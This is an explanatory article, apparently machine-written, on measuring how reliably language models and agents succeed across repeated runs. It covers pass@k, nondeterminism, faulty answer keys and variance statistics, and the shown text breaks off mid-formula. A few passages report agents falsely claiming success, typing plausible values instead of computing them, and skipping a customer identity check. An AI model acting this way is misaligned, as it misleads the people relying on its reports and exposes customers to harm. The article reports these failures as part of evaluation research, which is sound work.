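# Measuring the reliability of language models separately from their capability

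## What a benchmark score measures and what it leaves out

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. The software running the model picks one, appends it, and repeats until the answer is complete. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. So do agents, in which the model also takes actions such as searching the web, editing files or issuing a refund.

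Developers and buyers compare language models using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks, each with an input and a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded, and the result is usually the percentage of tasks the system solved. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, a 2025 survey by Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, describes task completion as still the predominant measure of an agent's performance. But because the percentage is an average, it doesn't show whether a system that solved a task once would solve it again. For someone about to hand work over to the system, that can matter more than a difference of a few points in the score.

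Testing terms vary between laboratories. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives plain definitions. A run is one complete attempt at a task from a fresh start (Anthropic calls this a "trial"). A grader is whatever scores the attempt, such as software tests, a comparison with a stored answer, a second language model working from a rubric, or a person. Some graders examine the transcript, which is the full record of what the model wrote and did. Others examine the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end of the run. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight but the airline's database contains no reservation, only a grader that checks the outcome will detect the failure.

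A harness is the software around a model that gives it instructions and tools and carries out its actions. Anthropic also uses the term "evaluation harness" for the separate software that runs the tasks and adds up the grades. No model can act as an agent without a harness, so an agent's score measures the model and the harness together. Below, "system" means that combination.

### Why the same question can get different answers

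The variation begins when the software picks a token. Most products draw tokens at random, weighted by their probabilities, instead of always taking the most probable one. If a model gives one token a 70% chance and another 30%, about three runs in ten will take the less likely token, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that choice. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks a less probable token. Agents make many such choices in a row, and *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) describes how sampling adds randomness at every decision point, so that one model calls different tools on different runs of the same task.

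Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness but does not guarantee identical answers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can vary with how many other requests a server is handling. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran most of the tests in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* at temperature zero to see the variation that remains without random sampling.

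### Accuracy as an average of success rates

A system usually succeeds at a given task on some runs and fails on others. Its per-task success rate, written p, is the probability that it succeeds on that task in one run. Anthropic gives the example of a system with a success rate of 90% on one task and 50% on another. Evaluators can't observe p directly, but they can estimate it from repeated runs. Four successes in five runs, for example, give a rough estimate of 0.8.

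Accuracy follows from these rates. In one pass through a benchmark of N tasks, each task adds one success with probability p and none otherwise, so the expected number of successes is the sum of the rates. Dividing by N gives

accuracy = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

which is the average per-task success rate. Researchers also call it pass@1. Three tasks with rates of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 have an accuracy of 80%, and so do three tasks with rates of 0.8 each. Any list of rates with the same mean produces the same accuracy, and a published score does not reveal which list lies behind it. Nor can a single pass recover the list, because it supplies one success or failure per task. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a paper on clinical agents, makes the same point about individual attempts: one run shows whether the agent was right, and gives no information about its consistency.

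Readers also tend to infer more from an average score than it shows. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, uses the example of a model that answered 430 of 500 questions. The score describes only those 500 questions, but people quote it as evidence of "strong reasoning ability", which also covers other wordings, formats and conditions of use. In its publication AI 800-3, the US standards agency NIST has proposed separating two quantities, which the trade outlet ExecutiveGov summarises as benchmark accuracy, for a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, for a broader population of similar questions. Neither quantity measures whether repeated runs agree, even if the benchmark represents its field perfectly.

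### Two systems with the same score

Suppose two systems both have an accuracy of 80% on a benchmark of 100 tasks. System A solves the same 80 tasks every time and always fails the other 20, while System B has an 80% chance of solving each task on any run. Two other measures, pass@k and pass^k, distinguish the systems. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Both are averaged over the tasks.

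| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Per-task success rate | 100% on 80 tasks, 0% on 20 | 80% on every task |
| Accuracy (pass@1) | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success in five runs (pass@5) | 80% | 99.97% |
| Five successes in five runs (pass^5) | 80% | 33% |

Extra runs don't change A's results. For B, the probability of five successes in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The probability of five failures in a row is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, so five tries almost always include a success.

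Running the whole benchmark twice shows the difference. A solves the same 80 tasks both times. On average, B solves 64 tasks both times, fails 4 both times, and solves the other 32 only once. B's two totals might be 79 and 82, which look stable even though about a third of the individual results changed.

An airline that lets an agent handle refunds unsupervised would prefer A, because its staff can find out which kinds of request A gets wrong and send those to a person. They could not do this with B. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton, bases its case for measuring reliability largely on the point that targeted remedies are possible only when failures fall on a fixed, identifiable subset of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that approves a refund request on three attempts and denies the identical request on two, which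 exposes the company to complaints and possibly to legal liability. A's advantage depends on somebody finding the 20 tasks it fails. A customer whose request is among them, and who has no one else to turn to, would be better off with B.

A programmer with a good set of software tests would choose B. The programmer can rerun the task whenever the tests fail, and will get a working solution after 1.25 attempts on average, including on the 20 tasks that A never solves. This works because the solutions are easy to check. Without a check, a person looking at five different answers does not know which to keep. Taking the majority answer helps when answers are short enough to compare. B is right in at least three runs out of five about 94% of the time, while A stays at 80%. Someone with one task drawn at random, one attempt and no way to check the answer has no reason to prefer either system.

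Anthropic similarly recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents whose users expect the same behaviour every time. In its worked example, a success rate of 75% gives a 42% chance of three successes in a row, since 0.75³ ≈ 0.42. This calculation is valid only for a single task or for a benchmark on which every task has the same success rate. Raising an accuracy of 80% to the fifth power would put the chance of five successes in a row at 33% for both systems in the table, but the correct figure for A is 80%.

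### Two meanings of capability

Asked which of the two systems is more capable, researchers would disagree, because they use the word in two ways.

Some researchers define capability as what a system can do at its best. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, uses pass@k because a model that fails a hard question once may still solve it given more tries. *AGPO* (2026), another paper on training, reports that recent work widely uses pass@k to measure a model's "reasoning capability boundary". *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) calls best-case performance "aptitude" and defines unreliability as the gap between the best and worst cases. By these definitions, B, at nearly 100%, is the more capable but less reliable system.

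Others use "capability" to mean accuracy. The Princeton comment to NIST uses the phrase "capability (accuracy)" as if the words were interchangeable, and by that definition A and B are equally capable and differ only in reliability. Even the same metric can be used for either concept. Pass@1 is the measure of capability in the Princeton comment, while *AGPO* treats it as a proxy for the reliability of a model's most probable line of reasoning. A claim such as "capability has grown faster than reliability" therefore means little unless it specifies how each was measured.

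From here on, capability means what a system can do at its best, as estimated by pass@k or by a high percentile of repeated scores. This definition rewards luck. A program that guesses at random on four-option questions gets 25% right with one try per question, but with eight tries it picks the right option at least once on 90% of them. Best-case scores are informative when a lucky success is unlikely, as in writing a long computer program, but nearly worthless on multiple-choice tests when k is large.

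Reliability is how dependably a system succeeds when the same task is run again. Consistency alone is not enough, because a system that fails every task on every run is perfectly consistent but useless. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately measure consistency separately from accuracy, so such a system would get the maximum score for consistent outcomes, although its pass^k is zero. They also use "reliability" more broadly, to include robustness to changed conditions, the ability of a system to predict its own failures, and limits on the harm a failure does.

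Lee distinguishes reliability from capability more sharply than most. Lee argues that a model should always fail a task it cannot do and always complete one it can, so mixed results on the same task suggest a failure of reliability. This is persuasive for the tasks Lee studied, which take about 20 rounds of tool use and are hard to complete by accident, but it would be a poor inference from a quiz, where a model can guess the right answer.

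Rabanser and colleagues accept that the distinction between capability and reliability would disappear at 100% accuracy, but they point out that agents are well short of that on realistic benchmarks. How close an agent needs to get is a matter of judgement. *New Paper*, a companion essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, puts the threshold for high-stakes autonomous work between 99.9% and 99.999%. At 99%, an agent that handles a thousand requests a day still gets about ten wrong, with no warning as to which ones.

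### The reliability of a test

Psychologists and educators used "reliability" to describe a property of a test long before anyone applied the word to language models. Livingston's *Test Reliability* (2018) defines it as the consistency of scores across different days, editions of the test, or markers. A candidate who retook a reliable exam a week later would get about the same mark. Lee and Harris's *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2025) treats reliability together with measurement error, within three established theories of testing.

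Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, from the same textbook as the chapter on validity, applies this older sense of reliability to AI. It opens with an example in which the ranking of ten models changes when a colleague repeats the evaluation with a slightly different prompt and a different random seed. It also distinguishes reliability from correctness with the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are repeatable but wrong.

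A benchmark and the system it tests can differ in reliability. If system B attempts 10,000 tasks instead of 100, each with the same 80% success rate, its total score will fall within one percentage point of 80% on nearly every run. The score is then very stable, but B is as erratic on each task as before. A score can also vary when the system doesn't, as when system A writes the same essay every time and two graders disagree about whether it passes. An evaluator who reports "high reliability" has to say whether the phrase describes the system or the test, because a larger benchmark makes the score more stable without making the system more reliable for the user.

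### What aviation and nuclear engineering do differently

Researchers who measure the reliability of agents have borrowed much of their approach from industries where failures can kill people. These industries do not accept good average performance as proof that a system is dependable. A nuclear reactor's protection system must respond identically every time conditions call for a shutdown. Aviation standards require flight-critical software to behave deterministically. Aviation regulators also sort failures by severity, from minor to catastrophic, and set a target probability for each class. The target for catastrophic failures is about one per billion flight hours. Benchmark accuracy does not distinguish failures by severity, so an answer in the wrong format and a deleted database each count as one failed task.

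In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system will do its job without failing for a stated length of time under stated operating conditions. Applying this definition requires knowing what counts as a failure, what demands the system will face, and which operating conditions are covered. Rabanser and colleagues argue that all three are unsettled for language-model agents. An agent may reach the right result by unsafe means, it may encounter web pages and instructions that nobody listed in advance, and the software around it keeps changing. The researchers offer their own measures as a working substitute while the field develops something more formal. Benchmarks avoid part of the problem because the evaluator chooses the tasks and controls the conditions, but the resulting success rate holds only for those tasks under those conditions.

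## Deciding what counts as a run and what counts as a failure

Before counting successes, an evaluator has to decide what may change between runs and which results count as failures. Two teams can test the same system on the same tasks and report different success rates because one team restarted its crashed runs or chose a different temperature.

Retries often cause such differences. Most harnesses resend a request when a server fails to respond. Rabanser and colleagues allowed up to three such retries. They also ended any run that lasted more than five minutes on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service requests, or ten minutes on GAIA, which tests general assistants on questions that require web searches and files. Automatic retries should count as part of the run if the finished product will also make them. But an evaluator who restarts a failed task and keeps the better result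 has measured pass@2, not the success rate. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026), a comparison of three ways to look up answers in company data, avoids this by scoring all 180 attempts, three for each of 20 questions under each method.

The first run deserves no special weight either. *MARO* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about Korean policy reports. One configuration averaged 1.544 points per answerable question in the first run, then 1.400 and 1.433 in the next two. It clearly beat two simpler configurations only in the first run, so an evaluator who stopped there would have reported a clear advantage that the later runs didn't show.

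### Six things that can change between runs

An evaluator can hold a source of variation fixed or let it vary as it does in ordinary use. Both choices are legitimate, but the results measure different things.

| Source of variation | Question answered by holding it fixed | Question answered by letting it vary |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | How dependable is the product at its actual setting? | Would another setting make it more dependable? |
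| Rounding on the server | How much do results vary for other reasons? | What will users of the ordinary service get? |
| Tools and network | How much of the variation comes from the agent? | How dependable is the whole service? |
| Simulated user | Does the agent treat identical messages alike? | Does it cope when customers explain themselves differently? |
| Version of a hosted model | How reliable is this version? | How reliable is the service over several months? |
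| Grader | Do the agent's results differ under one standard? | Does the verdict depend on who or what is grading? |

Someone deciding whether to deploy a product will usually want to test it with the temperature, servers and tools it will actually use, while keeping the model version and grader fixed. A developer looking for the cause of a fault needs to hold nearly everything fixed and let one source of variation change at a time.

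### Why temperature zero can mislead

Evaluators often set the temperature to zero to make their results easier to reproduce. If the product runs at a higher temperature, this can overstate or understate its reliability. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question with a single token and gives the right answer a probability of 70%. With ordinary sampling, users get the right answer in 70% of runs, but at temperature zero the software picks the more probable token, so the model succeeds nearly every time in the test. If the right answer has a probability of only 40%, users still get it in 40% of runs, but the model almost never gives it in the test. Testing at temperature zero therefore moves success rates towards 0% or 100%, which makes an erratic system look consistent.

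Agents make thousands of such choices per task, so the size of the effect is hard to predict. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their tests at temperature zero may overestimate reliability for agents that need a higher temperature to reach their best accuracy. Some of their 15 models were reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer. The researchers could not change the temperature of these models, so they ran them at the providers' defaults. A difference in consistency between a reasoning model and another model in that study may partly reflect the temperature settings.

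### Rounding differences on shared servers

Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), traced the rounding differences that remain at temperature zero to batching. A server groups requests from different users and processes each group together, and the size of the group affects how the processor divides up its long sums. The same group of requests would give the same results every time, but no user controls who else is using the server. The differences are often blamed on a graphics processor working on many sums at once and finishing the parts in an unpredictable order, but the lab found that this plays no part in ordinary text generation.

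Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, so counting different texts can greatly overstate how often runs differ in success.

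The lab then rewrote the server software so that it always added numbers in the same order, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The new software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some optimisation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a later method, LLM-42, in which the server runs as usual, then checks the output only for requests that need to be repeatable and redoes it where necessary.

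A fixed random seed makes the random draw of tokens repeatable, but it has no effect on numerical differences between servers, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. Those differences also shift token probabilities slightly at temperatures above zero, according to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026). *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that models' responses changed with the batch size and with the number and type of graphics processors. The problem was worst in reasoning models, where a tiny early difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning and a different answer.

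An evaluator who rents access to a model can't control any of this and should let it vary. Running the tests at both busy and quiet times of day will give a more representative sample of that variation than sending every request in one burst.

### Tools, simulated users and hosted models

An agent can behave identically on two runs and still get different results because a tool returned something different. *ContextNest* (2026) tested a common type of document search by sending each of 50 queries 20 times. The search returned varying sets of documents for 40 of the queries (80%), compared with 17% in a pilot with 22 documents. The full collection had 1,060 documents generated from ten templates, and near-duplicates may make unstable rankings more likely. Recording the tools' responses and replaying them removes this variation, but only for queries that the agent made during the recording.

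The contents of the collection also change. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) varied them on purpose. The researchers fixed a list of 400 questions before any searching began, then gave the same system none, one seventh, three sevenths or all of a web index, with the prompt format unchanged. They could study the effect of the change because they planned it and kept everything else the same. A live website that changes halfway through an evaluation has a similar effect, but nobody knows when the change happened.

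Simulated users add randomness. In τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer, and it may mention an important detail in its first message on one run and only when asked on the next. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 for this role in *SABER* and noted that such simulations simplify the variety of real human responses. A fixed script would remove the randomness but could not answer an unexpected question from the agent. For most conversational tasks, the better compromise is to fix the simulator's model and instructions and let its wording vary. The resulting success rate describes the agent together with that simulated customer.

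Companies that host models can also change a model without changing the name customers use. Evaluators can reduce this risk by requesting a dated version, as Cuadron and colleagues did with "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and by finishing all runs within a short period. *Beyond Reproducibility* cites earlier work that compares outputs to detect whether a provider has substituted a cheaper or less precise version. But one changed answer is weak evidence of a substitution, because an unchanged model produced 80 versions of one biography. To find out how reliable a service is over a year, an evaluator has to repeat the test during that year.

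### The grader

A grader that checks a database returns the same result for the same final state, but a language model used as a judge may not. The simplest way to test a judge's consistency is to save each answer and grade it several times, since any disagreement must come from the judge.

Automatic graders need checking too. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) re-ran the graders of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, on saved outputs. Some recorded passes scored zero the second time. They also checked whether an agent had computed its answer or just typed a plausible value, whether it had falsely claimed success, and whether the result held over five runs. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes cleared every check. The standard was demanding, because a pass also failed if the researchers could not re-run its grader offline, but the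 result shows that a recorded pass can leave a lot unverified.

### Exact repeats, paraphrases and injected faults

Exact repeats give the system the same request under the same conditions. They estimate the per-task success rate p, which is how often the system would succeed if the same customer asked again. A paraphrase test changes the wording but not the meaning, to check whether another customer with the same need would get the same result. In a fault test, the evaluator deliberately makes tools fail to see whether the agent recovers. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) treats the number of repeats, the amount of rewording and the rate of faults as three separate dimensions and warns that they can interact.

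For their paraphrase tests, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five versions of each task in the style of real users, with typing errors, abbreviations and missing capitals. They also told simulated customers to write in a matching style throughout the conversation. Paraphrasing a task without changing it can be difficult. In one of their examples, the task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The paraphrase names both France and Paris, which gives away two of the steps the agent was supposed to work out. Somebody should read the paraphrases before using them, to catch changes like this.

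Paraphrase tests also need exact repeats for comparison. Suppose a system succeeds 80% of the time whatever the wording. If the evaluator runs five paraphrases once each, one will fail on average, and its wording may look like the cause. To separate sensitivity to wording from run-to-run variation, the evaluator has to run each wording several times or compare paraphrases with exact repeats across many tasks.

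How a fault test handles retries matters as much as the rate at which it injects faults. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults into 20% of tool calls. Of these faults, 30% were timeouts, 25% server errors, 20% rate limits and 15% network errors, and the rest were incomplete, malformed or empty responses. But in their published pseudocode, the software around the tool retries up to three times before the agent sees a fault, and the chance of recovery is 30% on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 10%, so the agent sees a fault in only about 2% of all calls. This low rate may help explain why most models scored close to the maximum on this test.

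Faults also differ in how the agent should respond to them. *ReliabilityBench* distinguishes faults that a retry can fix, such as a brief timeout, from those that it can't, such as a suspended account. When a retry can't help, a reliable agent should stop and report the problem, but a grader that accepts only a completed task will wrongly count this as a failure.

### Defining failure

Suppose an airline tests its refund agent ten times on the same request. Six runs issue the correct refund, but in one of them the agent never checks the customer's identity. One run issues the wrong amount, one refuses the request, one exceeds the time limit and one ends when the test server crashes. The success rate is 60% if every run counts and 67% if the evaluator leaves out the crash. If a success also requires an identity check, these figures become 50% and 56%. A single success rate doesn't show which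 of these rules the evaluator used, so each kind of failure needs its own count.

Some mistakes produce no error message. In an example from *Look Before You Leap* (2026), an agent types a command with an invented option. The computer may report an error, which the agent can correct, or it may do something slightly different from what the agent intended. The paper calls the second case a silent failure, and later steps build on the mistake. Users face a similar problem when an agent fails but reports success. Sediqin and colleagues confirmed such false claims for every model they tested, and a benchmark score alone does not distinguish a false claim of success from an honest report of failure.

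**Refusals.** A customer can usually recover from "I don't know" more easily than from a confident falsehood. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, a method that turns questions into database queries gave inconsistent results on four of the five questions that required linking several facts. Running such a question only once could have recorded an honest refusal and missed a false answer on another attempt. Refusing is sometimes the right answer, as when a customer asks for a change that the airline's policy forbids.

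**Timeouts.** Whether a run times out depends on the limit as well as on the agent. Cuadron and colleagues stopped every run after 30 turns, and a higher limit might have turned some failures into successes. Evaluators should choose a limit that matches how long a real user would wait, and report how many runs reached it.

Sediqin and colleagues excluded runs that failed because of the test equipment. They identified these runs by signs such as exhausted credit, a dead test environment or a lack of tool calls. Excluding them makes sense when measuring the agent, but would be wrong for a company measuring its whole service, because customers experience these failures too. The rule could also exclude real agent failures, since an agent that gives up at once may make no tool calls either.

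**Harmful actions** need to be counted across all runs, including successful ones. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller gave a booking number. The caller is the account holder, so nothing goes wrong, but the same shortcut would let a stranger who had guessed the number change the booking. How to weigh such failures by severity is a separate question.

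Formatting errors may also deserve a separate count. Sediqin and colleagues sort a grader's checks into those that protect the result, those that enforce a method, and those that concern packaging, such as how the agent presents its output. A correct analysis in the wrong format might score zero, even though a human colleague could fix the format in seconds.

### How wrong answer keys distort the count

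All these counts depend on the answer key. τ-bench compares the final state of a database with a stored target, but many of the targets were wrong. Drawing on the audit by Cuadron and colleagues, Rabanser and colleagues found 24 of the 50 airline tasks faulty and used only the other 26.

One faulty airline target required the agent to send a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The airline's policy allowed this only after the customer had changed or cancelled the booking, which this customer did not want to do, so an agent that followed the policy failed. In the retail half of the benchmark, one target required exchanging an item for an identical one, which the shop's rules forbade. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the 26 remaining tasks reports that other airline tasks listed the wrong passengers or referred to dates that had already passed.

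Cuadron and colleagues estimated that the errors capped scores at roughly 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks. They corrected the keys, clarified the instructions and retested three models, averaging over three runs.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

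GPT-5 moved from last place to first. The errors had therefore changed the ranking of the models as well as lowering their scores.

Faulty tasks affect measured reliability less predictably than they affect accuracy. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that does the right thing every time fails every time and appears perfectly consistent. An ambiguous task can instead make an agent look erratic, although the fault lies in the task. Some customers in τ-bench, for example, ask to pay with "the credit card" when they have two on file, and the key accepts only one, so an agent that picks a card at random will succeed on half its runs. This may be why Rabanser and colleagues found that removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy across the board but did not reliably improve consistency.

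The cleaned subset may still contain vague instructions. Cuadron and colleagues judged 31 of the 50 airline instructions too vague, and the subset leaves out only 24 tasks, so it keeps at least seven of the 31, though somebody may have rewritten them since. The *Τ bench* article on systems-analysis.ru reports that the benchmark's maintainers released corrected tasks in March 2026 under the name τ³-bench and marked the original repository as outdated. Published τ-bench scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same version.

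### A document-search assistant tested ten times

*Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (Gupta, Bhatia and Li, November 2026) shows how much depends on these definitions. The researchers tested a deployed assistant that answers questions about product documentation and decides what to search for and when to stop. They asked it each of 739 questions ten times, with the model, tools, document collection and sampling settings unchanged. They counted a run as a success if it retrieved the page known to answer the question.

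The assistant found the right page in 61.5% of all runs. It found the page at least once for 69.4% of questions, and on all ten runs for 50.9%. It therefore always succeeded on about 376 questions, never succeeded on 226, and had mixed results on 137, or about one in five. On the questions with mixed results, it found the page in about 57% of runs. If every question had shared the average success rate of 61.5%, the assistant would have succeeded on all ten runs for fewer than 1% of questions.

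Gupta and colleagues compared every pair of runs for each question to find where the runs diverged. A language model judged whether the two answers meant the same thing. For the 8,092 pairs whose answers differed, about a quarter of the total, software found the first step at which the runs behaved differently.

| First difference between the two runs | Share of differing pairs |
|---|---|
| Searching for documents | 43.9% |
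| Writing the answer, after the same searches | 18.0% |
| Intermediate reasoning | 17.0% |
| Number of steps taken | 12.2% |
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Other | 3.0% |

The most common difference was the number of searches the assistant made at the start, which accounted for 20.1% of the pairs. For instance, when asked about usage reporting in one product, the assistant began with four searches on one run and three on another. In 185 pairs, the assistant made the same searches on both runs but still contradicted itself on facts, such as whether a user can reset a particular kind of test environment.

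The researchers did not test whether fixing the number of searches would remove a fifth of the disagreements. It might not, because the first difference between two runs need not be the cause of their different answers. The breakdown also leaves out pairs that gave the same answer, so it doesn't show how often two runs made different numbers of searches and still agreed. The exact shares depend on the similarity thresholds the researchers chose.

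Their definition of success also has limits, because an assistant can retrieve the right page and misread it, or answer correctly from a different page. The figures of 69.4% and 50.9% therefore measure the reliability of the search, not of the answers.

### What to fix and record before the first run

Missing records can make a finished experiment impossible to interpret. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing them in order. In three of its comparisons the batch size had also changed, from 1 to 32, so the researchers could not attribute the differences to the factor they were testing. Before starting, an evaluator should settle and write down:

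- the dated model version, temperature and other settings, and the version of the harness with its full instructions
- the provider and the times of the runs or, on the evaluator's own machines, the hardware, batch size and numerical precision
- the starting state of every database, file and memory, and how to restore it before each run
- whether tools are live or replayed, which documents they can search, and the limits on retries, time and steps
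- the model and instructions behind any simulated user
- the number of exact repeats, paraphrases and fault tests, with a rule that every run counts
- the categories of failure, and the evidence required to exclude a run as an equipment fault
- the version of the grader and the answer key, after a person has checked the key against the task's own rules
- where to save the full transcript and final state of each run, so that someone else can grade it again

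## Measuring how much results vary between runs

For pass/fail tasks, the common measures of run-to-run variation all derive from the variance of a single run's outcome. Graded scores, action sequences, costs and free text need other measures, which this section covers later.

### Variation on one task

Give a success the value 1 and a failure the value 0. On a task with success rate p, the average value over many runs is p. Variance is the average squared distance from that average. A success lies 1 − p away and happens with probability p, while a failure lies p away and happens with probability 1 − p. Therefore

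within-task variance = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variance is 0 if the system always succeeds or always fails, and it peaks at 0.25 when the success rate is 50%. Success rates of 10% and 90% both give 0.09, so the variance alone doesn't show whether a system usually succeeds or usually fails.

Two runs of the same task disagree when one succeeds and the other fails, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). This is twice the within-task variance, and it is easier to explain. A variance of 0.16, for example, means that 32% of pairs of runs disagree.

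### Splitting the total variance

Now pick a task at random from a benchmark and run it once. The result is again 1 or 0, and its average is the benchmark accuracy, m, so the total variance is m(1 − m). Every system with an accuracy of 80% has a total variance of 0.16. What differs between systems is how that total splits into two parts:

m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The first part is the average within-task variance. The second is the between-task variance, which measures how widely success rates differ across tasks. The formula holds because the average of p(1 − p) equals m minus the average of p², and the variance of p equals the average of p² minus m². Adding them cancels the average of p² and leaves m − m². Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the same split for agents and note that it also works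 for scores with partial credit.

The intraclass correlation is the between-task variance divided by the total variance. The table shows it for systems A and B from the opening section, and for the three tasks with success rates of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, which also average 80%.

| | System A | System B | Rates of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-task variance | 0 | 0.16 | 0.113 |
| Between-task variance | 0.16 | 0 | 0.047 |
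| Total variance | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Intraclass correlation | 1 | 0 | 0.29 |

For system A, 80% of tasks lie 0.2 above the average and 20% lie 0.8 below it, so the between-task variance is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.

The intraclass correlation is also the ordinary correlation between the results of two runs of the same task. So after one failure on a randomly chosen task, the chance that a retry also fails is (1 − m) plus the intraclass correlation times m. This is 100% for A, 20% for B and 43% for the three tasks.

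### Correcting for a small number of runs

A system looks more consistent than it is if the evaluator uses p̂, the success rate observed over K runs, in the variance formulas without correction. System B's true success rate is 80% on every task, but if it attempts each task five times, some tasks will show three successes and others five. This scatter adds 0.16/5 = 0.032 to the apparent between-task variance and lowers the apparent within-task variance by the same amount. The evaluator would report an intraclass correlation of 0.2 instead of 0. With only two runs per task, the figure would be 0.5.

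Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, use two corrections:

within-task variance = average of p̂(1 − p̂) × K/(K − 1)

between-task variance = variance of p̂ − (corrected within-task variance)/K

Both need at least two runs per task. The second result can be slightly negative by chance when tasks barely differ, and it is then reasonable to report 0.

Estimates of the intraclass correlation fall as the number of runs increases if they aren't corrected for run-to-run noise. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues tested GPT-4o with web search on the hardest level of GAIA. They estimated an intraclass correlation of 0.43 from two runs per question, 0.34 from eight and 0.30 from 64. They explain that the variance between questions is overestimated when there are only a few runs. The formula in their main text does not subtract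 run-to-run noise from that variance, which would produce this kind of decline. Uncorrected estimates can be compared only when they use the same number of runs per question.

### Why the intraclass correlation can mislead

Because the intraclass correlation is a ratio, it can rise even when runs disagree more often. On the same GAIA questions, Mustahsan and colleagues report an accuracy of 6.6% and an intraclass correlation of 0.30 for GPT-4o, against 44.2% and 0.63 for GPT-5. They conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent as well as more accurate. But multiplying the total variance by the within-task share gives a within-task variance of about 0.043 for GPT-4o and 0.092 for GPT-5. Doubling these gives the chance that two runs of the same question disagree, which is about 9% for GPT-4o and 18% for GPT-5. GPT-4o's runs rarely disagree because nearly all of them fail. GPT-5 has the higher intraclass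 correlation because its success rate varies widely between questions.

The same researchers borrow thresholds for the intraclass correlation from clinical measurement, where 0.75 or more counts as good and less than 0.5 as poor. These thresholds work badly for judging a product. A system that succeeds 99.9% of the time on every task has an intraclass correlation of 0, the worst possible value, although almost any user would be very happy with it. If a system succeeds on every run of every task, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined.

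The intraclass correlation also depends on the choice of tasks. *EVA-Bench* (2026) reports that differences between voice-agent scenarios explain only 27–31% of the variance in task completion, while Zhou and colleagues report intraclass correlations between 0.59 and 0.95 on programming problems. Voice agents may well be more erratic, but a benchmark whose scenarios are all about equally hard would also give a low figure. Reporting the within-task variance next to the intraclass correlation helps to separate these explanations.

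Readers also need to know which differences an intraclass correlation describes. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) reports an intraclass correlation of 46.1% for different configurations of a scientific coding agent, which varied in such things as how much information the agent received. This figure measures how well one run distinguishes configurations, so it can't be compared with a figure for differences between tasks.

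### The Princeton outcome consistency score

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton use a score that does not depend on the spread of difficulty. For each task, it divides the variance p(1 − p) by its maximum of 0.25 and subtracts the result from 1:

outcome consistency = average of [1 − 4p(1 − p)] = average of (2p − 1)²

A score of 1 means that runs of the same task always have the same result, and 0 means that every task is equally likely to succeed or fail on each run. System A scores 1 and system B scores 0.6², or 0.36.

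The score treats success and failure alike, so a system that always fails scores 1. If developers improve that system until it solves each task half the time, its score falls to 0, and it returns to 1 only when the system always succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, and suggested that this is because larger models know more ways to solve a task. Some of the smaller models' consistency could also come from tasks they always fail. Comparing scores only on tasks that both models solve at least once would help test this, although selecting tasks by their results introduces some bias.

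With few runs, the score is too high. The observed rate p̂ varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/K, and squaring turns that variation into a positive error. The average of (2p̂ − 1)² is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

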